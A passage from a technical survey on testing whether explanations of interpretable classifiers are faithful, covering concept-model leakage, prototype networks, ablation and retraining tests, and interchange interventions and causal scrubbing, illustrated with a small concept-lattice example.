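Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage lacks information it needs. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes "benign leakage", in which the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting an attribute. To encourage this, the paper adds a loss that penalizes the model for predicting the wrong label when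 every attribute is set to its true value.

The main demonstration uses photographs of 200 bird species with only 22 attributes. One model has 500 extra unnamed units, while the other has none and uses independent training.

| | With 500 unnamed units | Without unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Attribute AUC (50% is chance) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The model with unnamed units also responded better to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the lists shared 4.31 units, almost as many as the lists from two copies of the model without unnamed units (4.45). Without the added loss, they shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when attributes are missing, but shows that the added loss fixes this in several of them.

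This is a good argument that such models are useful, but a weaker defence of their explanations. The unnamed units probably account for most of the difference of nearly 26 percentage points, and an explanation that lists attributes omits them. Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle whether the explanations are faithful, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when attributes are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. But in a hard model, the attribute values completely determine the prediction. Missing attributes often make the prediction wrong, which reduces the model's accuracy but not the faithfulness of its explanations.

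A partial explanation is acceptable if it comes with a measure of how much it leaves out. Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, splits each output score into contributions from named concepts and a remainder, and reports both. The bird classifier's last step is linear, so a program could do the same for every photograph by separately adding up the contributions of the 22 attributes and those of the 500 unnamed units.

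### Prototypes that look similar only to the network

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. The best-known one is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018). It might label a photograph as a cardinal because one region resembles the head of a cardinal in a training photograph. ProtoPNet uses these comparisons to compute its classification, so the explanation is causally faithful at that step. *This Looks Like That* contrasts this with methods whose prototypes take no part in the computation.

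The network converts each region of the image into a list of numbers z. Its similarity to a prototype p is

s = log[(‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)]

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two lists and ε is a small positive constant. If ε is negligible, a distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69 and a distance of 0.02 gives 3.9. The last step uses the highest similarity found for each prototype. At the end of training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest region of a training image, so that it can show the user a picture.

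A user who sees the two pictures side by side will assume the network matched them by features they visibly share. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions with photographs of birds. First, they added noise too faint for people to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head had correctly matched the head in a test photograph, but after the noise was added it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The network still labelled the bird correctly, so someone who checked only the labels would not have noticed the change.

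In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of half the species into low-quality JPEG files, which looked almost unchanged. After training, compressed test images matched sensible prototypes with high similarity. The similarity fell sharply when the researchers used uncompressed versions of the same images. The network had therefore been comparing traces of compression as well as parts of birds, but the explanation showed only a highlighted region of a bird.

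Someone has to design the noise in the first experiment, but the second problem could arise by accident, for instance if a hospital collected most images of one disease from one scanner. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. They urge caution but accept that prototypes are often useful. Their evidence is mainly example images, which show that the mismatch exists but not how common it is.

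### Selections that encode the label

Some models select part of the input and predict the label from that part alone. Jacovi and Goldberg's experiment with film reviews, described earlier, showed that the choice of part can itself reveal the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens because the selector and the predictor are trained together, which lets them develop a code for the label.

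Suppose a selector reads the whole document and passes one word to the predictor. It passes "earth" if the document also contains "orbit" or "launch", and "soil" otherwise. The gardening article contains "soil". The predictor learns that "earth" means Space and "soil" means not Space, so the system labels all four documents correctly. Its explanation for d1 is "earth", which was the predictor's only input. But all four documents contain "earth", and the selector determined the label by checking for "orbit" or "launch", which the explanation leaves out.

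Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor that learns to estimate the label from any subset of the input and never learns the code. When it sees only the word "earth", it would give Space a probability of 75 percent, because three of the four documents that contain the word are about space. The original system is right every time, which the word "earth" alone can't explain.

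The warning sign is this gap, not a low probability in itself. Rule A labels every document that contains "earth" as Space, and its explanation is also "earth". The rule is right for only three of the four documents, so there is no gap, and its explanation is faithful.

Jethani and colleagues also propose a fix, REAL-X, which trains the selector with a predictor that can estimate the label from any subset of the input. The selector then gains nothing by encoding the label in its choice of words, because the predictor relies on what each word normally indicates. They report that REAL-X did better than earlier methods in quantitative tests and in an evaluation by radiologists.

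### Self-explaining graph networks

Many self-explaining graph networks similarly select some of a graph's nodes and connections, such as a group of atoms in a molecule, and present the selection as the reason for the label. But if the nodes exchange information before the network makes its selection, the values of the selected nodes may depend on parts of the graph that the explanation leaves out.

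*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines the degree of faithfulness of such an explanation as the harmonic mean of its sufficiency, S, and its necessity, N, which is 2SN/(S + N). A tester measures S by changing the rest of the graph and N by changing the explanation. The degree of faithfulness is zero if either S or N is zero.

The paper examines trivial explanations, which are the smallest parts of a graph that receive the same label on their own as the whole graph does. It proves that for some tasks these explanations have zero faithfulness. For example, a classifier might answer "uniform" if every node in a graph is blue. In a graph of ten blue nodes, a single blue node is a trivial explanation because the classifier would also label that node "uniform" by itself. But deleting it leaves nine blue nodes and the same answer, so its necessity is zero, which makes its degree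 of faithfulness zero. The classifier answers "uniform" because all ten nodes are blue, and no small part of the graph can show that.

A misleading explanation can also get a perfect score on other measures. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) proposes a self-explaining network and evaluates it with two fidelity scores. Fidelity+ is the change in output when one removes the influence of the selected subgraphs, and should be high. Fidelity− is the change when one keeps only those subgraphs, and should be low. The overall score is the difference between the two.

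Suppose every document graph has a header node and a footer node. A selector reads the whole document and picks the header if the document is about space and the footer if it is not. The predictor can then classify the document by which node it receives. If a tester removes the header from a Space document's selection, the predictor loses its only evidence and the output changes. If the tester keeps only the header, the output stays the same. Both tests give ideal scores, although the header has nothing to do with the document's subject. Scores calculated this way test whether the predictor depends on the selection, which the design already guarantees.

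To find such a code, a tester has to change the rest of the graph and rerun the whole system, including the selector. Replacing "orbit" and "launch" with words about gardening would make the selector pick the footer, and the label would change even though the header was still there.

### The lattice designs at risk

FCA-CLNet, the network whose ten hidden units start out as lattice concepts, is the most exposed to leakage. Its units output soft values, and its training penalises only wrong labels. Parisini and colleagues treat a bottleneck model trained this way as an ordinary end-to-end network. A tester can round the ten activations to zero or one, refit the output weights and compare the accuracy. A large drop would mean the label depended on intermediate values, which the explanation leaves out.

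FoCA-CBM, the image classifier with attribute layers at several depths, does train its units to match their attributes, but it gives this part of the loss a weight of only 0.01. Weights in different papers are not directly comparable, so the low weight is a reason to test for leakage, not evidence of it. If FoCA-CBM does leak, its list of attributes is probably not the cause, because every image of a class has the same attributes, and the correct attributes therefore determine the class if no two classes share a list.

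Parisini and colleagues' comparison could also help explain why FoCA-CBM was more accurate with joint training than with independent training. The tester would give the jointly trained model the correct attributes at every layer. If it then did worse than a model whose classifiers had learned from correct attributes, leakage would explain at least part of joint training's advantage. Vemuri and colleagues' finding that corrections improve FoCA-CBM's predictions does not rule out leakage.

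Parakal's graph classifier uses concept whitening, which Mahinpei and colleagues tested on images of the digits 1 to 6. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left "is a 3" out of training. The dimensions passed the standard checks for purity, but the researchers could still predict any of the three concepts from any dimension they examined. The checks reduce each dimension to a single value per image, while the rest of the network receives a grid of values. Two dimensions can also be uncorrelated and still contain a lot of information about each other. Parakal's alignment scores therefore can't show that a dimension carries only its own concept. A tester should try to predict the other concepts from all the values that dimension passes on.

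The network that predicts edges between documents and concepts resembles both a hard bottleneck model and a selector, because its yes-or-no edges determine which concepts count towards the label. It was trained to reproduce the lattice, not the labels, so training did not reward it for encoding the labels in its edges. But Mahinpei and colleagues' random attributes show that many yes-or-no values together can be predictive whatever they are supposed to mean, and this classifier has 4,916 concepts. A useful control would replace each concept's keywords with a random set of the same size, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat the classification. If accuracy stayed close to 0.74, it would depend little on the keywords in the explanations.

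Prototype mismatch is a risk for designs whose attributes come from an internal measure of similarity. For example, FCA-CLNet's attributes for bank data are clusters of similar clients. If an explanation describes a cluster by its typical member, readers may assume that the other members resemble that client in the same respects. Showing several members, including some from the edge of the cluster, would let readers check whether they do.

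Trivial explanations can be a problem even for the JSM method, which has no hidden layers, because it must check the whole document for negative hypotheses before assigning a positive label. Suppose the training data produced the positive hypothesis {earth, orbit} and the negative hypothesis {compost}. A document containing only "earth" and "orbit" would get the positive label, but adding "compost" would make the result contradictory. The explanation should therefore give the positive hypothesis and state that the document contained no negative one.

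## Ablation tests

Ablation tests check whether removing something an explanation names, such as a word or concept, changes the classifier's output more than removing something else of the same size. The results are easy to misread. If several features of the input support a label, removing one of them may change nothing. An ablated input may also differ so much from the training data that the classifier would behave oddly whatever the tester removed.

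### The procedure

1. Choose what to remove, and match it to the explanation. Deleting the word "earth" from d1 switches off all four concepts, so the score falls from 8 to 0. Removing only the concept {earth} leaves the words in place and takes 3 points from the score, which falls to 5.
2. Choose a replacement value. The usual choices are zero, the average over the training data, and a resampled value, which comes from another training example.
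3. Measure the change in the score or probability as well as in the label. A fall from 8 to 5 leaves d1 labelled Space, but it uses up the whole margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat the test with random items of the same number and kind, and compare the results.

The replacement value can determine the result of an ablation test. The table shows d1's score after the tester replaces the value of one concept unit, using averages over the three Space documents and the gardening article.

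| Concept removed | Score with zero | Score with the average |
|---|---|---|
| {earth} | 5 | 8 |
| {earth, orbit} | 6 | 7 |
| {earth, launch} | 6 | 7 |
| {earth, orbit, launch} | 7 | 7.25 |

All four documents contain "earth", so the average value of the {earth} unit is 1, and replacing the unit's value with the average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero gives the same concept the largest effect of the four. Zero is better for testing whether the classifier used a concept, while the average shows whether the concept sets this document apart from typical ones. Resampled values give the same scores as the average when averaged over many draws. However, each resampled value is one that some document produces, while the average may not be, as with 0.5 for the {earth, orbit} unit.

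### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two measures for explanations that select part of an input. For an input x, a selection r and a predicted class j, they are

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

where m(·)_j is the probability that the model gives to class j. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes the selection, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the selection, so despite its name a low value is good.

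The same calculation works with the score of d1 in place of a probability.

| Concepts in the explanation | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {earth} | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| {earth} and {earth, orbit} | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| {earth, orbit} and {earth, launch} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| all four | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The two measures add up to 8 in every row because the score is a sum. Comprehensiveness is what the named concepts contributed, and sufficiency is what the others contributed. So for a classifier that only adds contributions, reporting both measures on the raw score gives no more information than reporting one. With a threshold, the two can give different information. Removing {earth, orbit} and {earth, launch} makes d1 lose its label, but those two concepts alone are not enough for d1 to get the label.

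Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues test these methods by removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averaging the drops. They repeat the test with random scores. The table shows results for two of their datasets. The gradient method measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each word, and LIME fits a simple surrogate to the model's outputs on altered versions of the text.

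| Importance scores from | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, all three methods did better than random scores. On the sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention lowered the probability more than keeping random words did. Readers can tell that the figure of 0.583 is worse than chance only by comparing it with the figure for random words.

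DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question. They did not apply their faithfulness measures to models that select some words and predict from those alone, because they considered such models faithful by construction. But these models can encode the label in their choice of words, so testers should measure their faithfulness too.

### Nested concepts

Replacing any one of d1's four concepts with zero leaves a score of at least 5. Removing two at a time gives a different result, but a tester who removed only one at a time would find that none of the four is necessary and might conclude that the classifier does not use them.

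| Concepts removed from d1 | Remaining score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| {earth} and {earth, orbit} | 3 | not Space |
| {earth} and {earth, launch} | 3 | not Space |
| {earth} and {earth, orbit, launch} | 4 | not Space |
| {earth, orbit} and {earth, launch} | 4 | not Space |
| {earth, orbit} and {earth, orbit, launch} | 5 | Space |
| {earth, launch} and {earth, orbit, launch} | 5 | Space |

Removing {earth} together with any other concept changes the label. Removing concepts one at a time did not reveal this because the concepts are nested. A document that contains "earth" and "orbit" also contains "earth", so {earth, orbit} is never active without {earth}, and either can compensate when the other is removed. Every concept lattice has this redundancy, and it gets worse as the lattice grows because each concept contributes a smaller share of the score.

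The tester should therefore remove concepts in groups. Testing every group is impractical, because even the 552 concepts in Parakal and Kuznetsov's lattice for Space form 152,076 pairs. The tester can instead remove all the concepts named in an explanation at once, or remove them cumulatively, starting with the largest contribution, and note when the label changes. With cumulative removal, the label for d1 changes after two concepts are removed.

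In such a small lattice, a change of label is hardly evidence for the pair that the explanation named, because four of the six pairs change the label when removed. The scores are slightly more informative. Removing {earth} and {earth, orbit} lowers the score by 5 points, while removing a random pair lowers it by 4 on average.

The groups should also respect the order of the lattice. A document without "orbit" lacks both {earth, orbit} and {earth, orbit, launch}. If the tester removes both concepts from d1, the remaining two are exactly those a document with "earth" and "launch" would activate. Removing {earth, orbit} alone leaves its subconcept {earth, orbit, launch} active, which cannot happen in any document. Of the 15 possible groups of one to four concepts, only four leave a combination that some document could produce. The scoring rule adds up whatever remains, but a network with further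 layers has never processed the impossible combinations.

Random groups need the same structure as the group under test. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random rectangle, and trained a new network on the results. Accuracy was 71 percent with scattered pixels and 28 percent with rectangles, although neither choice depended on any network. A tester who compares a nested group of concepts with scattered ones could similarly mistake the effect of nesting for the merit of the explanation.

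### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting "earth" from d1 leaves {orbit, launch}, but every Space training document that contains those two words also contains "earth", so the closure of {orbit, launch} includes "earth". A training document's set of words always equals its closure, because the document is itself one of the objects that have those words. An ablated set that differs from its closure therefore cannot match any document in the context. A set that equals its closure may still match no document. For example, {earth} equals its closure, but none of the three Space documents contains "earth" alone.

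Unfamiliar inputs don't make the test misleading for the scoring rule, because the rule is defined for every set of words. Its score of 0 for {orbit, launch} correctly shows that it needs "earth". A trained network also gives an output for {orbit, launch}, but nothing in training determined what that output should be. Suppose a network outputs "not Space" for every unfamiliar combination of words. If "earth" were deleted, d1 would then lose its label even if the network had used only "orbit" to classify the original document.

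Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

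Some deletions avoid the problem because they leave the words of a real document. Removing "launch" from d1 produces the words of d2, and removing "orbit" produces those of d3. Before running a test, a tester can list the ablated versions that match real documents and give the results for those versions more weight. "Earth" cannot be tested this way because every Space document in the table contains it, so the tester would need to find documents about space that do not mention the earth. The tester should also check that the program does not close each document's set of words before scoring it, since that step would restore "earth" and make the ablation look harmless.

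### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the importance an explanation method gives them, replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting. If the explanation method found the pixels that matter, the new networks should be less accurate than ones trained after random removal. Three common methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random removal, while two that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

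ROAR's drawback as a test of faithfulness is that it examines a new model. Suppose we delete "earth" from every document and rebuild the example lattice.

| Intent in the rebuilt lattice | Extent |
|---|---|
| the empty set | d1, d2, d3 |
| {orbit} | d1, d2 |
| {launch} | d1, d3 |
| {orbit, launch} | d1 |

The extents have the same sizes as before, so d1 still scores 8, and d2 and d3 still score 5. The gardening article contains only the empty intent and scores 3. All four labels are still correct, so ROAR would rate "earth" as unimportant, although the original classifier cannot label any document Space without it. ROAR's result shows that the data let a classifier label these documents correctly without the word.

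The same confusion probably affects Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data. They generated 16 features. Only four contain information about the label, but all 16 contain a share of the same random noise, which is about ten times as strong as the information. When they removed the twelve uninformative features first, a linear model that was not retrained lost accuracy quickly, and they took this as evidence that tests without retraining are misleading. But a linear model can use those twelve features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. If this model did so, the fall in accuracy correctly indicated that it relied on the twelve.

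Redundancy causes a further problem, because a retrained model can replace a removed word with another that carries similar information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a film review that calls the film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it". After "great" is removed, a retrained model can use "liked". Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the importance of the remaining words after each round of removal and retraining, so later rounds remove the substitutes too. In one set of medical records, only the recursive version showed that gradient explanations were better than random. For the example lattice, later rounds would remove "orbit" and "launch", after which all four documents would look the same. But each round examines a new model, so the result describes how an explanation method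 performs on a task and provides little evidence about one explanation of one deployed classifier.

Song and colleagues found that a better ROAR result need not come from a better explanation. They blurred the importance maps without using the network, so the blurring could not add any information about it. Gaussian blurring still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different blurring method improved it in 74. This is probably because blurred maps cause solid patches to be removed, which are harder for a network to fill in from the surrounding pixels.

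### Resampling, and training on ablated inputs

Resampling keeps the classifier unchanged and takes the replacement from another training example. It works well for "orbit", which appears in two of the four documents, because d1 then either stays the same or becomes a copy of d3. It fails for "earth" because every document that could supply a replacement also contains the word. The table compares three ways of testing "earth" in d1.

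| Method | Score of d1 | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "earth" and keep the classifier | 0 | whether this classifier needs the word |
| Resample "earth" and keep the classifier | 8 | whether the word distinguishes d1 from other training documents |
| Delete "earth" everywhere and rebuild the lattice | 8 | whether some classifier could do without the word |

Only deletion tests the explanation's claim, and its result is trustworthy here because the scoring rule defines an answer for every input. A developer can bring a neural network closer to this by including ablated inputs in its training data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do this for text classifiers in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random share between 0 and 100 percent and replace that share of the words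 with a mask marker. The model has then been trained on texts with any number of words missing, so a tester can mask words without retraining it.

A statistical test also checks whether the masking worked. It compares the model's internal values for each ablated text with its values for randomly masked texts from a separate validation set. A low p-value means that the ablated text is unfamiliar to the model. A high p-value is reassuring, but the test may have missed a difference. Across 16 datasets, explanations that work by masking words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients.

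In their paper on the language model Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues make this a general requirement, which they call validity. A test is valid if training prepared the model for the altered inputs or altered internal values that the test uses. For changes to a concept unit, this means staying within the range of values the unit takes on real data. Causal faithfulness also requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change correctly, which they write as

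|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts before the test, and ξ is the tolerated error. The full explanation of d1 meets this requirement with no error at all. It gives {earth} a contribution of 3, and removing {earth} lowers the score by exactly 3. This is a stricter test than looking for a large drop, since an explanation that exaggerates a contribution fails it as well.

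Training on ablated inputs can change which words a lattice network depends on. If a developer deletes words at random and keeps the labels, the training data will include {orbit, launch} with the label Space. The network will learn to give that label without "earth" and may come to depend on the word less than an ordinary network would. The test is then valid for the new network, which is the one the developer should deploy, but it can't be used to judge a classifier already in service.

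### Switching off 1 percent of FoCA-CBM's attributes

In the ablation test mentioned earlier, Vemuri and colleagues switched off a random 1 percent of FoCA-CBM's attributes. For comparison, they did the same to a model whose attribute hierarchy came from the language model GPT-4 instead of a concept lattice.

| Dataset | Hierarchy | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
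| ImageNet100 | lattice | 91.88 | 60.57 | 31.31 |
| ImageNet100 | GPT-4 | 91.47 | 89.20 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR100 | lattice | 79.47 | 51.06 | 28.41 |
| CIFAR100 | GPT-4 | 80.35 | 76.16 | 4.19 |
| AwA2 | lattice | 92.13 | 91.51 | 0.62 |
| AwA2 | GPT-4 | 92.67 | 92.30 | 0.37 |

Vemuri and colleagues interpret a small drop as a sign of leakage and a large drop as a sign of little leakage. They reason that a leaky model spreads information about the label over many units, so it can lose a few with little effect, while a model that uses each unit only for its own attribute cannot. On this interpretation, the lattice gives cleaner attributes than GPT-4 does.

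The AwA2 result does not fit this interpretation. The lattice model lost only 0.62 points on AwA2, less than the GPT-4 model lost on either of the other datasets, so by the same reasoning it should be leaky. The difference between the two hierarchies on AwA2 is also smaller than the variation between training runs. Redundancy among the attributes is a simpler explanation for the small loss. AwA2 has 85 attributes, so removing 1 percent removes about one, and the average class has 31. A model with no leakage could lose one attribute and still recognise most animals from the other 30.

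The large drops are harder to explain. ImageNet100 has 700 attributes, so 1 percent is seven, and an average class has 18. If the seven are a typical random sample, about 83 percent of the images lose none of their class's attributes. If the model uses attributes as yes-or-no facts, its predictions for those images should not change, because the attributes switched off were already absent. Even if all the remaining images became errors, accuracy would fall by about 17 points, but it fell by 31. On CIFAR100 the corresponding limit is about 15 points, and accuracy fell by 28. An unusual sample containing very common attributes could exceed these limits. Otherwise, the model's predictions must have been affected by changes in attributes that the images did not have.

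One possible cause of the drop is the replacement value, which Vemuri and colleagues do not state. FoCA-CBM's classifiers receive each attribute as a raw score, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. A score of −5 means that the attribute is almost certainly absent, while a score of 0 means a probability of 50 percent. If "switching off" an attribute means setting its score to 0, it raises the probability of an absent attribute to 50 percent. The drop would then measure how badly the model handles values that were rare in its training.

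The other possible cause is leakage. A classifier that gets label information from the exact scores of absent attributes would also lose accuracy when those scores change. In the comparisons by Parisini and colleagues described earlier, the leaky models were the ones that lost accuracy when the researchers replaced the models' scores with correct yes-or-no values. A large drop can therefore indicate the opposite of what Vemuri and colleagues suggest.

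Their test shows that, on two of the three datasets, the lattice model depends more on individual units than the GPT-4 model does, but it does not show what information those units carry. The test only removes attributes at random, which is normally the control in an ablation test. Without a comparison with attributes chosen for a reason, it cannot support any particular explanation that the model gives.

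A more informative version would need four changes:

- Set each removed attribute to the score that the model typically gives it when it is absent, and report that value.
- Switch off attributes that the image has and attributes that it lacks in separate runs. Any large effect of the absent ones is a warning of leakage or fragility.
- Train a classifier on the correct yes-or-no attributes and remove the same ones from it. Its drop is what a model without leakage would lose, given how redundant the attributes are.
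- Remove the attributes that the explanation names for each image, and compare the drop with that from an equal number of other attributes that the image has.

Retraining the classifiers without the removed attributes, while keeping the rest of the network fixed, would help separate fragility from lost information. If accuracy on ImageNet100 returned to about 90 percent, that would mean the remaining units still held nearly everything the model needed, and most of the 31-point drop came from values unfamiliar to the classifiers.

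## Interventions on internal units

Ablation shows how a classifier behaves when part of it is removed. A tester can also set a unit to a chosen value and compare the output with the lattice's prediction, to test whether the classifier uses the concepts in the lattice to reach a decision.

### Setting a concept unit by hand

The tester first writes down the predicted label. The program then processes the document, replaces the unit's value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The table shows this test on the two earlier networks with four concept units. One of these networks also has a direct connection from the word "orbit" to the total.

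| Intervention | Prediction from the lattice | Concept units only | With the direct connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch {earth, orbit} on in a document with only "earth" | 5, Space | 5, Space | 5, Space |
| Switch {earth, orbit} off in d2 | 3, not Space | 3, not Space | 5, Space |

Switching the unit on gives the predicted result in both networks. Only the earlier test of switching it off in d2 reveals the direct connection, because d2 contains "orbit" and the other document does not. A tester should therefore switch the unit both on and off, and include documents in which a suspected bypass path is active.

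The values 0 and 1 are an easy choice here, but units in trained networks take many values, and the tester may not know which value corresponds to "present". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns that interventions of this kind change both the variable and how the rest of the network processes it. An extreme value makes this worse. It is safer to use a value that the unit produces for another document.

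### Swapping values between documents

An interchange intervention takes its replacement value from a second document, called the source, and inserts it while the network processes the first document, called the base. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, build a theory of faithful explanation around such interventions. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding changes inside the network. For a concept lattice, the test has five steps:

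1. Write the lattice account as a small causal model. Here, the words determine the lattice score S, and the label is Space if S is at least 5.
2. Map each variable to part of the network, for example S to the unit that holds the lattice score.
3. Run the network on the source and record the mapped unit's value. Then run it on the base with that value inserted, and read the label.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model.
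5. Repeat for many pairs of documents. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same label.

Suppose a network classifies a document as Space when 0.2·S + 2·h is at least 1. The value h is 1 if the document's header contains a certain word outside the lattice, and 0 otherwise. Document A has S = 8 and h = 1, and document B has S = 3 and h = 0.

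| Run | S | h | Network's total | Network's label | Label from the lattice account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unchanged | 8 | 1 | 3.6 | Space | Space |
| B unchanged | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | not Space | not Space |
| A with B's S | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | Space | not Space |
| B with A's S | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | Space | Space |

The network and the lattice account agree on both unchanged documents but on only one of the two swaps, so agreement is 100 percent and interchange accuracy is 50 percent. The other swap fails because the header word adds 2 to A's total through the bypass path, so A would be above the threshold even with a lattice score of 0.

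Each swap changes the total by exactly 1, which is 0.2 times the difference between the two scores, so the lattice explanation is right that the network uses S for both documents. Its error is the claim that the label depends on the lattice alone. An explanation of A that attributed 1.6 to the lattice and 2 to the header would be faithful.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example. Its network is correct on all four possible inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps produce the wrong output, so its interchange accuracy is 81.25 percent. The paper also introduces a method for training a network to match a causal model under swaps. Developers could use this method to stop concept units from drifting during training, as long as they hold out some documents and types of swap for the test.

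### Choosing the swaps and the units

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. The choice can change the result considerably. For instance, swapping a document's values with its own changes nothing, so interchange accuracy on such swaps is just ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note. Adding the two swaps of this kind to the example would raise its score from 50 to 75 percent.

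Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. Suppose 10 percent of documents resemble A, the rest resemble B, and the tester draws bases and sources at random. Only swaps with an A-like base and a B-like source fail, and these make up 9 percent of swaps, so the network scores 91 percent. A network that ignored S and used only the header word would score 82 percent. A tester should therefore report the score separately for swaps that should change the label under the lattice account. On those, the two networks score 50 and 0 percent.

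The mapping can also make the test too easy. If the tester maps S to a whole layer containing both S and h, each swap copies all of that layer's values from the source into the base. The network then gives the source's label, and interchange accuracy is 100 percent despite the bypass path. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, in general, agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* therefore tests whether a proposed part of a network is minimal and preserves the behaviour. For a lattice, the tester can report how many units each swap replaced and whether a smaller set works equally well.

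Mapping concepts to the wrong units can lead to the opposite error, in which the test misses structure that is present, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns. In a network built around a lattice, the design specifies which unit stands for which concept, so a low score is evidence against the explanation. If the lattice was extracted after training, a low score may only mean that the tester chose the wrong units.

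### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually change the internal values identified as important in an explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead takes the values that should be irrelevant or interchangeable under the explanation and replaces them with values from other inputs. These replacements should not affect the model's behaviour. If they do, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

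The lattice account of the example network treats the header word as irrelevant. Scrubbing tests this by exchanging the header values of A and B. The exchange lowers A's total to 1.6 without changing its label, but it raises B's total to 2.6 and changes its label to Space. This shows that B's label can depend on the header word, whereas the swap of lattice scores showed that A's label does not depend on the lattice.

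Scrubbing can also find a bypass path that swapping the lattice score misses. Suppose the tester replaces A with document C, which has the same lattice score of 8 but no header word. Swapping S between B and C gives totals of 0.6 and 1.6, both as predicted, so interchange accuracy is 100 percent even though the bypass path exists, because it is inactive in both documents. Scrubbing would reveal the path by drawing header values from a larger collection that includes documents like A.

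The account also treats all scores of 5 or more as interchangeable. Replacing C's score of 8 with 5 gives a total of 1, so C keeps its label. Without the header word, the network follows the lattice rule exactly.

Like ablation, scrubbing can create combinations of values that never occur in the training data, such as h = 1 with a score of 3 if only Space documents contain the header word. A tester can check whether a new document could have both by trying to write one and running the whole network on it.

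### Testing the order of the lattice

Every document that activates {earth, orbit} should also activate the more general concept {earth}. The tester can first count the unchanged documents that violate this order. The tester can then switch on {earth, orbit} by hand, but this should activate {earth} only if the network computes {earth} from {earth, orbit}. The causal model must therefore specify the direction of the connections before the test.

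Suppose three networks have the same extent sizes and the same four units, {earth}, {earth, orbit}, {earth, launch} and {earth, orbit, launch}. In the parallel network, each unit depends only on the words in the document. In the general-first network, each unit below the top depends on the units directly above it. The {earth, orbit} unit requires the {earth} unit and the word "orbit", the {earth, launch} unit requires the {earth} unit and the word "launch", and the {earth, orbit, launch} unit requires both middle units. In the specific-first network, a unit is active if the document contains its intent or if any unit below it is active. All three networks give the same score to every unchanged document, but they respond differently to interventions.

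| Network | Switch {earth, orbit} on in an empty document | Switch {earth} off in d1 | Switch {earth, launch} on in d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
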